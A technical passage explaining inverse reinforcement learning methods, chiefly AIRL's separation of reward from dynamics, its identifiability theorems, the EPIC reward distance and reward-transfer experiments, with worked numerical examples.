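The weakness arises because the log-ratio depends on specific tokens. Razin and colleagues show that raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. They also found evidence against another explanation, that a log-ratio model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, the log-ratio model picked the correct one of two routes 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route itself. This failure to generalise differs from entanglement with the dynamics, and a correct account of the transitions would not fix it.

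Entanglement returns when something other than the model adds to the text. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations with several turns and to agents that browse the web. The next state then includes a user's reply or the contents of a page, and the log-ratio contains the average of V(s') over the possible replies. Adding up the formula along a conversation gives

total reward = V(s₀) + sum of β log(π/π_ref) + total luck,

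where luck is again the amount by which each outcome beat its expected value. The value of the prompt still cancels between two conversations, but the luck does not. If DPO ignores it, the model's words get the credit for a user's helpful reply. The averages inside the log-ratios also go out of date when the users or the web pages change, just as the commuter's old odds of a jam did.

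## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) separate reward from dynamics?

AIRL jointly learns one function for the reward in each state and another for the state's long-term value. If training succeeds, the value function accounts for where actions lead, and the reward function contains only what the demonstrator wants. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for tasks such as simulated walking, where the states are continuous and the algorithm has no model of the dynamics. They built on the earlier ideas of estimating Z from samples and training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from a learner's.

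### Estimating Z from samples

The backward pass that computes the partition function Z on a road map has to visit every state, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from sampled trajectories instead. If the samples come from a known distribution q(τ), then

Z ≈ the average of exp(total reward of τ) / q(τ) over the samples.

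Dividing by q(τ), as in importance sampling, corrects for how often the sampler produces each path. In the three-path example, with a reward of log 3 for reaching A, the true Z is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the sampler picks all three paths equally often, the division gives 9 for the path through A and 3 for each of the others, which average to 5. If it picks A 98% of the time and each exit 1% of the time, the division gives 3.06 for A and 100 for each exit. The long-run average is still 5, but ten samples will usually all be A, giving an estimate of 3.06.

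The best sampler picks the paths 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Every path then gives an estimate of exactly 5, so a single sample is enough. But this is the distribution that the reward implies, and finding it means solving a reinforcement learning problem for the current reward. Many earlier algorithms solved that problem again after every change to the reward, and others kept a fixed sampler. Guided cost learning alternates between adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using the current estimate of Z, and slightly improving the sampling policy on the new reward plus entropy. Gleave and Toyer point out that the sampler need not be optimal at any stage, because the weights correct for the difference.

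The samples must also include the demonstrations. If no sampled path reaches A, the estimate of Z does not depend on the reward for A, and the observer can raise the likelihood without limit by raising that reward. Finn and colleagues report that this kind of failure was common when they used small batches without the demonstrations.

They tested the method on a two-armed PR2 robot, guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack in every trial and to pour almonds into a cup in 85% of trials. An earlier method with a fixed sampler succeeded in 0% and 10% of trials, respectively. In these tests, the policy and reward were trained together on the new position of the rack or cup. When they instead reused a finished reward to train a new policy, the plate task still succeeded every time, but pouring succeeded in only 34%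 of trials. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward learned with it will transfer, even if only the position of the cup changes.

### A classifier in place of the likelihood

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consist of two models that train against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is

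D = p / (p + q).

The generator learns to produce samples with a high D. The two models reach equilibrium when q = p, where D = 1/2 everywhere.

In IRL, the demonstrations are the real samples and the learner's policy is the generator. An image generator usually cannot compute q, but a policy can, because it consists of action probabilities. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore put the known value into the formula, so that the discriminator has to learn only p:

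D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)).

Here π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learner's policy, and f(τ) is the learned total reward minus log Z. The discriminator is optimal when exp(f(τ)) equals the demonstrator's probability for the trajectory, regardless of the learner's current policy.

Suppose the learner in the three-path example starts by taking each path a third of the time. The best D is then 0.64 for the path through A and 0.38 for each of the others. The corresponding f is log 0.6 = -0.51 for A and log 0.2 = -1.61 for the others, and the difference of 1.10 is the reward for reaching A. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D becomes 0.5 for every path, but f stays the same.

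Finn and colleagues prove that training these two models is equivalent to guided cost learning. The log Z that minimises the discriminator's error is the importance-sampling estimate from an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner trajectories. With that Z, the gradient for the reward matches the gradient of the MaxEnt likelihood, and the generator's objective is the expected reward plus entropy. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. They remark that random dynamics make little difference, because the transition probabilities cancel between the two terms of the discriminator. But if the rest of the formula stays the same, the result is the 2008 distribution, which treats random transitions as partly under the agent's control.

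### Imitation without a usable reward

A few months earlier, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had applied an ordinary discriminator to demonstrations. They questioned the effort of learning a reward first when the goal is only to imitate behaviour, and their method, GAIL, produces a policy directly.

They start from causal-entropy IRL with a separate reward for every state and action. If an observer finds such a reward and then trains an agent on it, they prove, the agent visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match, so an observer who needs only the behaviour can match the frequencies and skip the reward. An exact match is a poor goal with limited data, because the agent would have to avoid every situation missing from the demonstrations. GAIL instead minimises the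 Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, which a discriminator can estimate from samples. (In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is the probability that a step came from the learner, the opposite of the convention here.)

On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL used demonstrations efficiently but needed about as much practice in the environment as training the demonstrator from scratch.

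GAIL's discriminator can't be used as a reward after training. Fu and colleagues note that it ends up at 1/2 for every state and action, so it rates all behaviour equally. A discriminator from earlier in training doesn't work either, because its output depends on the learner's behaviour at that point. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on 65% of mornings and the learner on 50%. The log-odds of the best discriminator, log D - log(1 - D), are log(0.65/0.5) = 0.26 for the bridge and log(0.35/0.5) = -0.36 for the ring road. If the learner overshoots to 80%, they become -0.21 and 0.56. The learner can use these values to correct its behaviour, but they don't measure what the commuter wants.

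### From whole trajectories to single steps

The discriminator with the policy's probability filled in does retain a reward, but Fu and colleagues found that comparing whole trajectories gave estimates too noisy to train on. They applied the same formula to single steps:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

At the optimum, the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's policy π_E, and D is 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp(f(s,a)) = π_E(a|s), so

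f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a).

The learned f is the demonstrator's advantage, a reward entangled with the environment's dynamics. Switching from whole trajectories to single steps makes training practical, but an observer who learns only this f gains nothing over copying the policy.

The switch has another cost during training. *f-IRL* (2020) writes out what the discriminator equals when it has converged for a fixed learner. Solving that equation for f gives

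f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)),

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the demonstrator and the learner visit state s. The second term favours states that the learner visits too rarely, and it vanishes only when the two visit every state equally often. With whole trajectories, the best f never depends on the learner. With single steps, it settles down only once the learner has caught up with the demonstrator.

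### A reward term and a shaping term

AIRL's answer to the entanglement is to build f from two functions of the state:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. In a deterministic environment, a soft-optimal demonstrator whose true reward is r(s) has the advantage

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s') - V(s).

So f can equal the advantage, as the discriminator requires, if g is the true reward and h is the demonstrator's value function. The value of a state depends on where its actions lead, and h is meant to capture that dependence. Rawat and Rust describe the same division, with g holding the intrinsic reward and h the contributions that depend on the dynamics. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h.

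Both terms are necessary. Without h, f would be g(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so it could not equal log π_E(a|s) unless the demonstrator chose all actions equally often. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms cancel and leave only the rewards and the starting value, so this problem does not arise. On a single step they do not cancel, and h has to supply the missing difference in value.

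Restricting g to the state is just as important. If g could depend on the action, one optimal solution would be g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) with h = 0, and the observer would again recover the advantage. Fu and colleagues' general formula allows g(s,a), which works for imitation, and Rawat and Rust also write the extracted reward as g(s,a). But the guarantee that g is the true reward up to a constant holds only for g(s).

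### The training loop

The observer begins with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and untrained functions g and h, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust g and h so that the discriminator gets better at telling the demonstrator's steps from the learner's.
3. Compute log D - log(1 - D) for each of the learner's steps.
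4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using these numbers as the reward.

The formula in the third step is the discriminator's log-odds. Since D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π) and 1 - D = π / (exp(f) + π), their ratio is exp(f) / π. Taking logarithms gives

log D - log(1 - D) = f - log π.

The average of -log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus. The resulting policy is soft-optimal for f, and also for g, because f differs from g only by potential shaping.

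The second step is ordinary classification. A small increase in f raises log D in proportion to 1 - D and lowers log(1 - D) in proportion to D. The demonstrator's steps therefore push f up, most strongly where the discriminator took them for the learner's, and the learner's steps push f down. When D is 1/2 everywhere, the total push is half of

(the demonstrator's average gradient of f) - (the learner's average gradient of f),

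the same comparison of observed and expected behaviour as in MaxEnt IRL. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two gradients match if the process is deterministic and undiscounted, f is already the advantage for some reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. They add that f may never be an advantage function during training, so this result helps explain why AIRL often works but does not show that it converges. Researchers also routinely use AIRL with discounting, where the match with the likelihood no longer holds.

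The observer never needs the transition probabilities. The dynamics enter the method only through the trajectories that the learner and the demonstrator produce, although the learner must be able to practise in the environment.

A reward trained alongside a policy can also lose information about mistakes the policy has stopped making. The policy's new trajectories contain no examples of those mistakes, so later updates can erase the low rewards that had discouraged them. An agent trained from scratch on the finished reward may then make the same mistakes. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the discriminator on trajectories from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

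Researchers disagree about what the policy's training signal achieves. With an unrestricted discriminator at its optimum, the signal is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the demonstrator takes a step and how often the learner does. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) concludes that AIRL minimises the KL divergence between the learner's frequencies and the demonstrator's. *f-IRL* objects that AIRL uses a discriminator with a special form. The objection does not apply if f can be any function of the state and action, because exp(f) / (exp(f) + π) can then take any value between 0 and 1. But if f = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s), the discriminator cannot represent every ratio, so the KL interpretation may not hold until the learner matches the demonstrator.

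### What the theorems say

Fu and colleagues prove three results about when a learned reward is disentangled. All three assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and two also need a condition on the dynamics that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. States connected by a chain of these links also count as linked. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

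Theorem 5.1 applies to any IRL method that finds a state-only reward r'(s) with the same optimal policy as the true reward in the demonstrator's environment. If that environment's dynamics are decomposable, r' equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Fu and colleagues state this for both deterministic and random dynamics, but Gleave and Toyer restrict it to deterministic ones. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is not sufficient by itself. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead requires the matrix P - I to have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the table of state-to-state transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix.

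Theorem 5.2, a converse, states that if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, then it depends only on the state. This holds for rewards of the form r'(s,a). Under dynamics where every action in a state leads to the same next state, a demonstrator with a state-only reward is indifferent between the actions, while a reward that favoured one of them would predict a preference. The theorem does not hold in general for rewards that depend on the next state. The reward g(s) + γh(s') - h(s) depends on s' but, by the shaping theorem, gives the same policies as g(s) under all dynamics. The proof relies on the three-state example, whose learned reward depends on the action.

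Theorem C.1 applies to AIRL itself. It assumes that

- the true reward depends only on the state,
- g depends only on the state,
- the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and
- training reaches the optimal f, which equals the demonstrator's advantage.

Then g(s) is the true reward plus a constant, and h(s) is the demonstrator's value function plus a constant. Gleave and Toyer add that γ must be greater than zero and that AIRL is not in general guaranteed to reach the optimum.

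### Why only one split fits

The proof of Theorem C.1 starts by setting the learned f equal to the advantage:

g(s) + γh(s') - h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') - V(s).

Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

[g(s) - h(s)] - [r(s) - V(s)] = γ[V(s') - h(s')].

This holds for every state s' that the agent can reach from s in one step. The left side does not depend on s', so V - h must be the same for all of these states. Any two linked states therefore have the same V - h. If every state is linked to every other, V - h is a single constant k, so h(s) = V(s) - k. Substituting this into the first equation gives g(s) = r(s) - (1 - γ)k.

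As a small example, take two rooms, A and B, with a reward of 1 for each step that starts in A and 0 for each step that starts in B. In either room the agent can stay or move to the other, and γ = 0.9. Both rooms offer the same choice of next room, so A's value exceeds B's by exactly the difference in reward, which is 1. The Q-value of going to A is therefore 0.9 higher than that of going to B, and a soft-optimal demonstrator picks A as the next room 71% of the time. Since log 0.71 = -0.34 and log 0.29 = -1.24, AIRL at its optimum satisfies four equations:

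| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | g(A) + 0.9h(A) - h(A) = -0.34 |
| A to B | g(A) + 0.9h(B) - h(A) = -1.24 |
| B to A | g(B) + 0.9h(A) - h(B) = -0.34 |
| Stay in B | g(B) + 0.9h(B) - h(B) = -1.24 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(A) - h(B) = 1, the true difference in value. Subtracting the third from the first gives g(A) - g(B) = h(A) - h(B) = 1, the true difference in reward.

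Suppose the door locks behind anyone who leaves A, so an agent in B can never return. A demonstrator with the true reward now stays in A on 96% of steps, and so does an agent that maximises g. An agent that uses log π_E as its reward still stays in A on only 71% of steps.

The rooms are linked because an agent in A can reach either of them in one step. Gleave and Toyer give two cases where some states are not linked. In the first, an agent can only alternate between two states, so no state leads to both. In the second, every action moves the agent to an adjacent square on a grid. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no white square is linked to a black one. An observer can then raise h by any number c on white squares, provided that g also rises by c on white squares and falls by γc on black ones. The equations still hold because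 the agent always alternates between colours. But in a new environment where the agent can stand still, a large c makes it stop on a white square even if the true reward gives it no reason to. Adding a "stay" action to the original grid links all the squares and removes this freedom.

The remaining constant is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. Otherwise, adding a positive constant to every step makes the agent prolong the episode, and adding a negative one makes it finish early. The theory avoids this problem by treating a finished episode as an endless stay in a final state with its own learned reward. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations leave out that state, which implicitly gives it a reward of zero. They cite a finding that a simulated hopping robot can learn seemingly competent behaviour from a fixed positive reward at every step until the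 episode ends. In such a task, good performance may be weak evidence of the learned reward's quality.

### When an action has several outcomes

With random dynamics, the advantage contains the average of V(s') over possible next states, but f contains h for the state the agent reached. Fu and colleagues suggest reading f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Gleave and Toyer point out that a function of s and s' may be unable to equal the advantage. If two actions in s can lead to the same next state, f gives both actions the same value for that transition, even if one action is better.

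The commuter's reward depends only on the state, yet AIRL recovers the wrong reward. With the true reward and values, f would be -0.16 when the commuter takes the bridge and finds it clear, and -2.86 when it is jammed. These average to -0.43, the log of the commuter's 0.65 probability of taking the bridge. But the discriminator classifies each step separately. The learner and the demonstrator meet jams equally often when they take the bridge, so a jam is no evidence about which of them is driving, and the best f is -0.43 for both outcomes. h must therefore be the same for a clear bridge and a jammed one. Both lead only to the office, so g must also be the same. To reproduce the commuter's 65/35 split, this common reward has to exceed the ring road's by 0.7. If the ring road has -2, AIRL gives the bridge -1.3 whether or not it is jammed, which is the entangled reward that fails when the roadworks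 begin.

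## Do AIRL's guarantees and transfer results hold up?

AIRL's guarantee holds when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Attempts to extend it to random dynamics have been less successful. The experimental evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues used AIRL rewards to train new policies in a maze with a moved wall and for a simulated robot with two disabled legs. But *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) found that AIRL rewards for the same maze task could fail even when the wall had not moved.

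### When behaviour determines a state-only reward

The guarantee requires all states to be linked, directly or indirectly. Two states are directly linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Cao and colleagues object that this definition leaves the role of the agent's actions unclear. If the agent has only one action, which can lead at random from any state to any other, then all states are linked. But the demonstrator never makes a choice, so its behaviour fits all state-only rewards equally well.

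The exact condition follows from their formula for the rewards that fit a policy, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s')]. If the reward depends only on the state, the right side must be the same for every action. Comparing each action a with a fixed reference action a₀ gives

λ[log π(a|s) - log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a₀)] v(s').

The left side measures how strongly the agent prefers a to a₀. The right side is the difference in value between the states they lead to, which is the only possible reason for a preference if both actions earn the same immediate reward. By Cao and colleagues' Theorem 5, some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some function v solves this equation for every state and action. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 40 equations for 10 unknowns, so most policies have no state-only explanation. An observer who knows the dynamics can therefore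 test the assumption that the reward is state-only.

Corollary 3 states when the solution is unique. If v and v + w both solve the equations, then in each state the expected next value of w must be the same for every action. The policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if, for every function that varies between states, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value.

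The commuter's choice at home does not meet this condition. The observer can raise the value of a clear bridge by 1 and lower the value of a jam by 9, and the average for taking the bridge stays the same, because 0.9 × 1 - 0.1 × 9 = 0. Now suppose the commuter can also leave early, which costs nothing and guarantees a clear bridge. Leaving early has a Q-value of -0.9, compared with -1.17 for taking the bridge at the usual time, so the commuter does it 1.31 times as often. The equation becomes

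0.27 = 0.9 × 0.1 × [v(clear) - v(jam)],

so the difference in value is 3. Both states lead only to the office, so their rewards also differ by 3, which is correct.

Corollary 4 repairs the original linking condition. It applies to deterministic dynamics, and also to random dynamics if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent lists of outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. In these cases, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The commuter at home originally had two actions, which were too few for three possible next states. Leaving early adds the third action needed.

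These results show what an observer could infer from the policy and the dynamics, which may be more than AIRL recovers. For example, AIRL's f(s,s') has the same value for leaving early and leaving at the usual time if both lead to a clear bridge. A method that averages v over the true transition probabilities, such as causal-entropy IRL with a state-only reward, could use the extra information.

### Demonstrators who pay for their actions

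Real agents often care about their actions as well as the states they reach. A robot uses energy to move, and a driver may pay a toll. A state-only reward cannot represent these penalties directly, but it can sometimes include them in the reward of the next state. If the commuter pays a toll of 0.5 on choosing the ring road, a state-only reward of -2.56 for that road, instead of -2, fits the behaviour perfectly. The policy passes the test in Theorem 5, but the observer mistakes the toll for a dislike of the road itself. This error matters if a diversion later sends drivers onto the road without charging them.

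In other cases, no state-only reward fits. Take the two rooms from the AIRL example, where each step that starts in A earns 1, each step that starts in B earns 0, and γ = 0.9, but now let moving between rooms cost 0.5. A soft-optimal demonstrator in A stays there 84% of the time, and one in B moves to A 65% of the time. If the reward depended only on the state, the choices in A would imply that A's value exceeds B's by 1.81, but the choices in B would imply a difference of 0.70. No v satisfies both equations, so AIRL's discriminator can't reach its optimum.

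Cao and colleagues suggest using the v that best fits the equations by least squares. This makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. In the example, it gives the true difference in value, 1.25, and the formula then recovers the true reward, including the penalty for moving. But this works only because the penalty is the same in both directions. If there were a penalty of 0.5 for leaving A and none for returning, the method would overstate the difference by 0.28.

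An observer who uses a state-only reward gets a worse result. The demonstrator spends 80% of its time in A, and a state-only reward reproduces this figure if A's reward exceeds B's by 1.53 instead of 1. This reward accounts for the cost of moving by overstating how much the demonstrator values A. Suppose the floor now revolves and carries the agent to the other room unless it walks against the motion, which costs the same 0.5. The learned reward still predicts 80% of the time in A, but the demonstrator would spend only 64% there.

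Fu and colleagues' imitation tests show that restricting AIRL to a state-only reward can hurt its performance even when the environment stays the same. On the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. The drop was much smaller on the other three tasks. The usual rewards for such robots include a small penalty for effort, which may explain part of the gap, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

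### A rank condition for random dynamics

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defends AIRL by replacing the linking condition with a rank condition. P - I must have rank n - 1, where P describes the transitions under the demonstrator's policy and n is the number of states. The paper claims this condition is enough even when the dynamics are random.

The argument starts from the error in the learned reward, b(s). If the learned reward reproduces the policy, some function f satisfies

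b(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) f(s') - f(s)

for every action a. Averaging over the demonstrator's actions gives (γP - I)f = b. With b = 0, γ approaching 1 and P - I of rank n - 1, the only solutions are constant, and the paper concludes that f must be constant and the reward correct.

This conclusion does not follow, because b is the unknown error and may not be zero. When γ is below 1, every f satisfies the averaged equation for some b, so the averaged equation does not restrict f. The restriction comes from requiring b to be the same for each action separately, and averaging over the actions removes this requirement.

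For an agent that can only alternate between two states, P - I has rank 1, as required, but Gleave and Toyer had already used this case as an example of a reward that behaviour does not determine. Their chessboard example also meets the rank condition. In general, the condition holds whenever the agent can get from every state to every other, however many steps it takes.

The paper also gives an example where all states are linked but the rank condition fails. A middle state leads to itself and to each of two outer states with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave the outer states. The paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward in this example. But if the agent chooses among three actions, each leading to a different state, the dynamics are deterministic and Corollary 4 implies that the policy determines the reward. If there is a single action with three random outcomes,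 the policy gives no information about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition nearly always holds in large environments. They draw the transition matrix P at random and prove that, as the number of states n grows, P - I almost certainly has exactly one singular value of zero, with all the others close to 1, so its rank is n - 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result.

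The proof assumes that nearly every state can lead to every other in one step, but most transitions are impossible in a maze or for a robot. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles, and in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider. More importantly, the condition isn't sufficient for transfer, so showing that it usually holds doesn't show that AIRL's rewards usually transfer.

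### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested state-only rewards on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. The learned state-only reward matched the true one up to a constant, and it led to optimal behaviour after they replaced the transition probabilities with new random ones. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, it was a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it under the new dynamics did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

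This success agrees with Corollary 3. Two actions with unrelated random outcomes are usually enough to reveal every difference in value, even though 16 possible next states are too many for Corollary 4 to apply. The success is weaker evidence for AIRL's discriminator, because Fu and colleagues also describe this test as MaxEnt IRL and computed the policies by soft value iteration, an exact planning method that is feasible on small problems.

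The larger tests used simulated physics. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that the only route was round the right side, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led to policies that consistently reached the goal. The rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the agent to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

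In the second test, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the average scores over five runs.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from whole trajectories | -43.4 |
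| Old GAIL policy, copied without retraining | -58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the reward captured more than the old behaviour. But the new policy closed only about half of the gap between the copied policy and one trained on the true reward. The third row shows that restricting the reward to the state is not enough by itself. The method in that row, which compares whole trajectories, also did poorly on most of the imitation tasks, where the environment did not change.

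*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another variant of AIRL, keeps a reward that depends on the action and bases the shaping potential on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, its rewards transferred to environments with different structure or dynamics. The theory gives no general reason to expect this. Fixing the potential selects one reward from Cao and colleagues' family, but that reward is the true one only if empowerment equals the demonstrator's value function up to a constant. The two differ, for example, when an agent wants to sit in a dead end, because it places a high value on a state with little empowerment.

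### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a new policy on a learned reward tests the reward only indirectly. The policy may do badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or do well even though the reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

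They therefore designed a measure of the difference between two rewards, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. The first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward R into a standard form,

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - γR(S,A,S')],

where the average is over states S and S' and an action A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Adding shaping to R changes the terms by amounts that cancel. Because the formula doesn't use the transition probabilities, it can also cover transitions that are impossible in the training environment.

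The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 - ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. It is zero for rewards that differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so the measure detects a difference that matters only after the dynamics change.

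The choice of coverage can hide this kind of difference. Suppose we compare two rewards in the two rooms without a penalty for moving: the true reward and the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Over the four transitions that the original rooms allow, both rewards have the same standard form, 0.45 for arriving in A and -0.45 for arriving in B. The EPIC distance is therefore zero, even though the log-probability reward gave the wrong behaviour once the door locked. If the coverage instead gives equal weight to all eight combinations of room, action and next room, including those where "stay" leads to the other room, the correlation drops to zero and the distance rises to 0.71.

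Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned one, even under new dynamics. The limit is proportional to both the distance and a factor K, which measures how much more often the agent makes a transition than that transition appears in the coverage distribution. If new dynamics allow a transition that the coverage distribution omits, K may be infinite, and the theorem then puts no limit on the loss.

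Later work found other weaknesses in EPIC. *STARC* (2023) points out that EPIC's limit depends on the overall size of the reward, while users want to know how much the agent might lose relative to what it could have gained. It proves that EPIC doesn't limit this relative loss, and that the EPIC distance can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that learned rewards for impossible transitions are often arbitrary and can distort the comparison. Leaving out these transitions would make the distance less noisy, but would also remove the evidence about what happens if they become possible.

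### A good policy with a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to compare four learned rewards in the maze with the movable wall. Two came from AIRL, one from regression on the true reward's values, and one from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The last two methods give the observer more direct information than demonstrations do. The researchers then trained policies from scratch on each finished reward and scored them by the true reward. In the table, scores nearer zero are better, and the EPIC distance is computed with coverage that mixes random and expert behaviour.

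| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | none | -5.19 | -6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | none | -5.47 | -6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.06 | none | -5.57 | -5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | -5.43 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | -5.05 | -30.7 | -29.0 |

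The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards were almost as good as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards did very badly, even in the original maze. Entanglement with the old wall can't explain that failure in the original maze, because the wall hadn't moved. The learning algorithm could also solve the maze, since it did so with the first three rewards.

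Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable on the transitions made by the policy trained alongside them, but not on those made by a policy trained from scratch. Early in training, a new policy enters parts of the maze that the demonstrator and the finished AIRL policy rarely visit. Late updates to the reward may have erased the low rewards that once discouraged such visits, and the new policy may then learn to stay in the wrong place.

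The policy trained alongside the reward avoids this problem because the discriminator keeps training and lowers the reward again whenever the policy returns to such a place. A long series of these corrections can produce a good policy even if no single reward in the series could. Fu and colleagues try to fix the problem by reusing trajectories from the previous 20 rounds, but this still leaves out the mistakes of the first rounds.

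AIRL's theorem assumes that f equals the demonstrator's advantage in every state, including those that appear in almost none of the demonstrations. Unlimited data would provide enough information about those states, because a soft-optimal demonstrator eventually tries every action. A few dozen competent runs through a maze do not provide that information, so the theorem does not cover this situation.

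Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to show how hard such errors are to detect. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is only 0.02 with coverage from random behaviour and practically zero with coverage from an expert, because neither often reaches that spot. The distance is 0.40 with the mixed coverage. New policies trained on Mirage scored about -30.

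### Which learning algorithm to use

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites three other studies that also found poor transfer from AIRL. All three ran it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies and adds its own entropy bonus. The paper attributes the poor transfer to SAC. It recommends recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's trajectories, and then using SAC to train the new policy in the changed environment.

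It tested this combination on three transfers between mazes with different walls and two from the normal ant, one to an ant with disabled legs and one to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the new policies came close to those that SAC trained on the true reward. SAC had imitated the demonstrator faster and better than PPO on four standard tasks, but the rewards recovered with it transferred poorly, so imitation performance is a poor guide to the quality of an AIRL reward.

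The algorithm used to train the new policy also mattered. With the rewards recovered by PPO, new policies trained with PPO did well after the simplest change of maze but clearly worse than those trained with SAC in the other four transfers. Some reported failures of AIRL may therefore be failures to optimise a usable reward.

The explanation for SAC's poor rewards is less convincing than the results. The paper proves that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the old dynamics, but the proof assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If both maximise reward plus entropy, as AIRL's theory assumes, the term cancels. PPO also has an entropy bonus, because AIRL's training signal, f - log π, contains one. SAC adds a second bonus, which could distort the reward, but the proof does not cover this effect.

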